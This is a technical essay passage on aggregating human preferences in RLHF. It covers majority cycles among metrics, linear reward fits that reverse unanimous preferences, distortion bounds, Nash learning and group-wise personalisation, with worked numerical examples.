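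Different standards can also produce cycles without any noise. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of language models' knowledge, but the voters were performance metrics, not people. In formal logic, for example, the models ranked from best to worst were GPT-4, Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5 on accuracy; Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on speed; and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Qwen1.5 on brevity of answers. With one vote per metric, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4.

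Gordienko and colleagues counted a subject among the 51 out of 57 if any three of the accuracy and efficiency metrics produced a cycle anywhere among the benchmark's 23 models. Even three random rankings of 23 models would usually produce a cycle, so the figure does not estimate how often raters' majorities form cycles. Accuracy and speed also conflict for technical reasons that need not apply to people, most of whom care about both.

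The example does show how careful, perfectly consistent raters could produce a cycle. If a third of them judged responses mainly by accuracy, a third by speed and a third by brevity, their majorities would form the same cycle, and asking each rater twice would reveal no errors. How often raters divide this way is an empirical question, and the benchmark results vary. Gordienko and colleagues tried 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, and in 1,426 of them the metrics' rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. Researchers could run the same test wherever several people have ranked the same responses.

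## What pooling loses when no cycle is present

If raters' majority preferences almost never formed cycles, a reward that agrees with every majority would nearly always exist. Training might still fail to find it, and even that reward could serve many people badly.

### Rewards that reverse a unanimous preference

A real reward model computes each reward from features of the text, which limits the rankings it can produce. In the simplest example from Nasipuri and colleagues, three responses have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward multiplies that feature by a weight, so it can only rise or fall as the feature increases. It can produce only two of the six possible rankings, and no weight puts the middle response first.

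*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that fitting a linear reward can reverse a preference that every rater shares, even when a different linear reward would have preserved it. The proof covers the Bradley-Terry loss and nearly any other convex loss a developer might use.

The construction starts with three responses and two features, which we can call length and accuracy:

| Response | Length | Accuracy |
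|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |

Two thirds of the raters like both features but give accuracy three times the weight of length, so they rank abc. The other third simply want short answers and rank cba. (Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the published proof contains an incorrect value. The raters' weights here are a corrected version.)

The Borda counts put b halfway between a and c, so the best rewards are evenly spaced, at about 0.94, 0.47 and 0. Because the lengths are evenly spaced too, a reward of 0.47 per unit of length fits perfectly. Any weight on accuracy would spoil the spacing by raising a and b together, so the fitted reward gives accuracy no weight, although most raters care about it most.

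We now add a near-copy of each response. The copies of a and b are shorter by 0.1. The copy of c, called c′, is shorter by 0.1 and more accurate by 0.05. Every rater prefers c′ to c, the minority because it is shorter and the majority because the gain in accuracy outweighs the lost length. Fitting all six responses gives weights of about 0.42 on length and 0.09 on accuracy, so c′ scores 0.04 lower than c.

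Two thirds of the raters submit the same ranking, so there is no cycle. A linear reward with weights of 1 and 3 would reproduce that ranking. The fit therefore violates both the Pareto condition and pairwise majority consistency.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains why this happens. When raters disagree, a large reward gap fits one group's labels but greatly increases the loss on the other group's, so disagreement limits the size of the weights. Within that limit, comparisons between responses with very different features have the most influence on the weights. Since c and c′ are nearly identical, ordering them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss.

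Noise removes this failure only in a formal sense. If each rater has a one in ten chance of submitting a random ranking, a large group almost never prefers c′ unanimously, so the Pareto condition no longer applies. But about 95 per cent of raters still prefer c′, and the fit still ranks c above it. Nasipuri and colleagues also simulated 11 raters by adding Mallows noise to one shared linear ranking of 50 responses. As the noise increased, the linear Bradley-Terry fit fell further behind their own method.

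### More flexible models and better data

A more flexible reward model can still fail. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomial rewards of any fixed degree can violate both conditions. Their counterexample for degree d uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for a linear reward, 8 for a quadratic and 112 for degree ten. They also prove that neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights can violate the Pareto condition, and they conjecture the same for larger networks, including transformers.

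These results show that failures exist but not that they are common. In the Habermas Machine data, the linear Bradley-Terry fit rarely reversed a unanimous preference, but it reversed non-unanimous majority preferences about ten times as often.

Changing the data works better, at least in theory. Hollender and Kraiczy represent each comparison as an arrow from one response's features to the other's. When all the arrows have the same length and point equally often in every direction, a linear reward fitted to the data respects every preference that all raters share, even between responses that are not in the data. This result assumes that each rater judges by a linear reward and that at least two raters' rewards point in different directions.

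With balanced arrows, the best fit cannot oppose something that every rater wants, because each rater's loss depends only on the size of the fitted weights and their angle to that rater's own weights. If a fit did oppose it, turning the weights towards it would lower every rater's loss. Covering all directions is not enough if the arrows differ in length. Developers can rescale the arrows to equal length, but they may need to reweight comparisons or collect more to balance the directions.

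Pairwise majority consistency can fail even with perfectly balanced data, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is always desirable. If two camps want different weights, the condition forces the reward to follow a camp with 50.1 per cent of raters, then switch entirely to the other if that share falls to 49.9 per cent. A blend of the two that shifts gradually with their shares may be more sensible. They also think the Pareto condition matters most when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because large groups of raters seldom agree unanimously.

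*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* instead replaces the loss with a voting rule. The rule fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the response with the most majority wins among those that some linear reward could put there without reversing a unanimous preference. The result satisfies the Pareto condition. It also satisfies pairwise majority consistency whenever a linear reward can reproduce the majority order. The guarantee assumes that each rater's ranking could come from some linear reward. Without that assumption, according to Nasipuri and colleagues, the rule may return nothing.

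### Slack and the choice of features

Nasipuri and colleagues' method always returns an answer. They add a correction to each response's reward, called slack:

$$r(c) = \theta \cdot x_c + \varepsilon_c$$

where x_c is the list of features of response c, θ the list of weights and ε_c the slack. In the example of three responses on a line, a weight of 1 and slack of 1.001 on the middle response puts it first. With enough slack any ranking is possible, so the method looks for the smallest total slack that satisfies every unanimous preference and every majority preference, apart from those it must drop to break cycles.

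Slack exists only for responses in the dataset, so a developer cannot use it to score new ones. A second version of the method therefore also penalises each preference that the linear part gets wrong by itself, and the developer keeps only the linear part.

On samples of 500 questions from the Habermas Machine data, this lowered the share of reversed preferences from 17.51 per cent with Bradley-Terry to 1.39 per cent. That is a fall of 16.12 percentage points, or about 92 per cent, though Nasipuri and colleagues call it a 16.12 per cent reduction. Reversals of unanimous preferences fell from 2.24 to 0.44 per cent.

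These errors were measured on the same preferences that the method used to choose its weights. Each sample contained about 3,000 pairs and the model had 768 weights, so some of the improvement may come from fitting details that don't carry over to new responses. Still, many of Bradley-Terry's errors on these data were avoidable, because another linear reward ranked those pairs correctly.

Adding features is the other way to reach more rankings. Dong and colleagues take the resulting loss beyond what a perfect predictor of the raters' splits would incur, and divide it exactly into two parts. One comes from features that fail to distinguish responses, and the other from splits that no single reward can match. Such splits can occur without a majority cycle.

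Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer a to b, 60 per cent prefer b to c and 60 per cent prefer a to c. If the features distinguish all three responses, the best rewards predict splits of about 57, 57 and 63 per cent, with an average excess loss of 0.0022 per comparison. If the features treat a and b as identical, the model can match both splits against c exactly, but it must predict an even split between a and b. The average excess loss rises to 0.0067, so the richer features are better here.

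In principle, richer features can never do worse if they include the coarser ones, since the model could still reproduce the coarser rewards. Dong and colleagues nevertheless found that an intermediate number of dimensions often worked best on real data, presumably because of limited data or imperfect training. They also prove that training the features and the reward together is not guaranteed to find the best balance. Noise that pushes every split towards 50–50 shrinks both parts of the loss, but only because it leaves less of the raters' preferences to predict.

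### A minority that never gets its answer

A reward can match the raters' split perfectly and still rank responses against the preferences of many of them. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer response a to response b and the other 40 per cent prefer b. There can be no cycle with only two responses. The fitted reward is higher for a by log 1.5, about 0.41, which predicts the 60–40 split exactly.

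The loss occurs when training turns this reward into behaviour. With the usual penalty on drift from the starting policy, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of a over b by 1.5 to the power β, where β again sets how strongly training favours reward. The table shows how often the best policy produces a for two starting policies.

| Training pressure, β | Start: a half the time | Start: a one time in ten |
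|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 5 | 88% | 46% |
| 10 | 98% | 87% |
| 20 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

Without the penalty on drift, the policy always produces a. It would do the same after a 51–49 split, or a unanimous vote.

With the penalty, the minority gets some answers it likes, but how many depends on both the raters and the starting policy. If the policy starts with even odds, its output matches the 60–40 split only when β is 1. If it starts by producing answer a 10% of the time, β must be about 6.4. Maura-Rivero and colleagues object that regularisation leaves the model partway between what raters prefer and a pretrained model that was never aligned with anyone's preferences.

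The harm also depends on whether the same people keep losing. If one group makes up the 40 per cent on every prompt, a heavily trained model never gives that group the answer it wants. If every prompt divides people afresh, everyone gets their preferred answer about 60 per cent of the time. Anonymous comparisons look the same in both cases, so the rewards are too.

Noise does not protect the minority. If random rankings replace half of the originals, the expected split narrows to 55–45, but at β = 20 a policy that started with even odds still produces *a* 98 per cent of the time. Adding raters makes the majority's win more certain.

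### How much people care

A majority can outvote a minority that cares far more. Suppose 60 per cent of people value response a at 0.5 and response b at 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other 40 per cent value a at 0 and b at 1. The average value is 0.30 for a and 0.64 for b. If everyone always picks the response they value more, a wins by 60 to 40, and a heavily trained policy gives people less than half the average value they would get from b.

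Distortion measures this kind of loss. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define it as the best achievable average value divided by the average value that a training method delivers, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss. They assume that each rater's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with that rater's own values, so that rater i picks x over y with probability

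$$\sigma\big(\kappa\,(u_i(x) - u_i(y))\big)$$

where u_i(x) is the value of x to rater i, between 0 and 1, and κ sets how closely choices follow values.

This randomness is useful because people choose less consistently when they care less. If κ is 4.6 in the example, someone who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 picks the wrong one 1 per cent of the time. The majority choose a only 61 per cent of the time, while the minority choose b 99 per cent of the time, so a gets 37 per cent of all choices and b wins. At κ = 20, choices are too consistent to reveal much about strength of preference, and a wins again with 53 per cent.

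Some information is still missing. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\kappa}}{1 - e^{-\kappa}}$$

when there are many responses, however many raters take part. In the proof, a small minority values only one response, a, and everyone else mildly values all the others. At κ = 4.6, for example, 2.3 per cent of people might value a at 1 and the rest at 0, while 97.7 per cent value a at 0 and everything else at 0.01. Every pair then splits evenly, so the comparisons give no clue as to which response is a. But a is worth about 2.34 times as much on average as any other response. The example does not depend on an exact tie. If a slightly smaller minority values a, then a loses every majority vote and is still worth more than twice as much.

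Nash learning from human feedback, a method that does not combine feedback into one reward, achieves this bound exactly. RLHF does worse. With no limit on how far the policy can drift, the trained policy always produces the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion is then at most D(κ)² and, when κ is large, at least about κ.

| κ | Wrong choice when the values are 1 and 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for the Borda winner |
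|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

Limiting how far the policy drifts from its starting point can make RLHF much worse, because the policy may have to choose between responses whose relative rewards are unreliable. Suppose raters compare almost everything with a response c that the starting policy hardly ever produces, so training can only choose between a and b. Let κ be 4.6, and suppose 96 per cent of people value c at 1, a at 0.22 and b at 0, while the other 4 per cent value only b, at 1. Against c, b wins 4.9 per cent of comparisons and a wins 4.6 per cent. Training therefore favours b, although a is worth about five times as much on average.

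At κ = 10, a minority of one person in 5,000 is enough to cause the same mistake, and the ratio grows to about 500. The worst-case ratio grows exponentially with κ, and it has no upper limit if developers choose the two responses in each pair together instead of drawing them independently. These examples require comparisons between responses very different from those the starting policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared responses come from that policy.

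Noise can therefore reduce this loss only if it depends on how strongly people feel. Random replacement doesn't depend on this, so in the example with values of 0.5 and 0.4 it would leave response a ahead at every noise level short of complete randomness. Mallows noise comes closer, since raters swap neighbours more often than responses far apart in their rankings. But the distance between two responses in a ranking depends on which other responses are on the list.

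The assumption that κ is the same for everyone also matters. A careless rater with strong preferences makes the same erratic choices as a careful rater who hardly cares, so the careless rater has less influence on the result.

### The case for a workable compromise

A chatbot developer might reply that every method of group decision loses something, and that a reasonable compromise is enough for a useful product. Under Gölz and colleagues' assumptions, averaging over comparisons often finds such a compromise.

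Suppose 55 per cent of people value a at 1, b at 0.9 and c at 0, while 45 per cent value c at 1, b at 0.9 and a at 0. Everyone values b almost as much as their favourite. If people always choose according to their rankings, a wins with a Borda count of 1.10 per rater, against 1.00 for b and 0.90 for c. But at κ = 4.6, people often choose b over their favourite and almost never choose their least favourite over b. b then wins 66 per cent of choices against a and 72 per cent against c, so the fitted reward ranks b first. The average value of b is 0.9, compared with 0.55 for a.

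This is a strong defence when people have different favourites but find many of the same answers acceptable. Choices also plausibly depend on strength of preference, since Ghafouri and colleagues expect raters to be more consistent when one response is clearly better. Gölz and colleagues regard the worst-case guarantee of 2.34 for Nash learning as reasonable, but their upper bound for the Borda winner is more than twice as high.

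The defence is weaker when no response is acceptable to both camps, as in the 60–40 split between a and b, where averaging picks the larger camp's answer. Gölz and colleagues themselves say that high average value is necessary but not sufficient for aligning a model with a varied population. The compromise also depends on which responses developers choose to compare, because adding a response can change the order of two others.

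### Methods without a single fixed reward

The alternatives to a single reward behave very differently on these examples. Assume that people always choose the response they value more, and that training has no limit on drift:

| Method | 60–40 split between a and b | 55–45 split with compromise b | Three equal camps in a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward | always a | always a | no basis for choosing |
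| Nash learning | always a | always a | each response a third of the time |
| Following a random rater | a 60%, b 40% | a 55%, c 45% | each response a third of the time |
| Separate policies for known groups | each camp's favourite | each camp's favourite | each camp's favourite |

Nash learning treats training as a game between two policies. Each produces a response, and a policy's score is the share of raters who prefer its response minus the share who prefer the other. The goal is a policy that no other policy beats on average. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that such a policy amounts to a maximal lottery, which mixes the responses in a cycle. They point out that with a single reward, by contrast, accidents of training may give one response a slightly higher reward and so bias the model towards it. Nash learning's distortion guarantee also holds regardless of how developers sample the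 comparisons or how tightly they limit drift.

Nash learning requires developers to give up a single score for each response and predict the result of every pairing instead. It also does not help an outvoted minority. If one response beats all the others by majority vote, an unrestricted policy always produces it, even if the majority is only 51 per cent.

Personalisation can help that minority. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that responds differently depending on which groups a user belongs to. A chatbot might infer these groups from the user's settings, custom instructions or saved memories. If two equally large groups each value only their own favourite response, any policy that treats everyone alike achieves an average value of 0.5, while one that responds to group membership can achieve 1.

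Training a separate policy for each group is easy if the groups do not overlap, but ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations of membership, each with little data. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm instead learns from one comparison per user. It guarantees, for every group at once, that no fixed mix of responses is much more popular with that group than the responses it gets from the policy. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, each group's distortion approaches a limit of at most D(κ) as the data grow. If nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite response that the drift limit allows, that group's distortion approaches 1.

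They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. That group therefore got roughly 93 per cent of the value its own best fixed mix could provide, rather than the 78 per cent it got under Nash learning.

Developers must choose the groups in advance and know who belongs to them during both training and use. For the same precision, a group that makes up 1 per cent of users needs ten times as many comparisons in total as one that makes up 10 per cent. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the worst-case guarantee is no better than for a policy that treats everyone alike. Noise in people's choices still helps, because perfectly consistent choices don't show how much the members of a group care.

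Personalisation cannot help when one decision affects everybody. For example, a system that allocates donated kidneys cannot give each camp its preferred allocation. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study such cases in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* by estimating each person's preferences separately. They assume that people's values are linear in a fixed set of features. They summarise a model by its "impact", which lists how much more or less of each feature its choices deliver on average than random choices would. A person's benefit from the model is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by the weight that person gives the feature.

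A developer can maximise average benefit while limiting the harm to any person or group, or can follow the preferences of a randomly chosen person, which Wojtowicz and colleagues call a random dictatorship. Under a random dictatorship, nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, and each camp's chance of getting its way is proportional to its size. But it never selects a compromise that nobody ranks first. In the 55–45 example, its average value would be 0.51, whereas b would give everyone 0.9.

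Maximising average benefit would choose b, but it requires enough comparisons from each person to estimate how strongly they feel. Someone must also decide how much weight each person gets and how much harm is acceptable.
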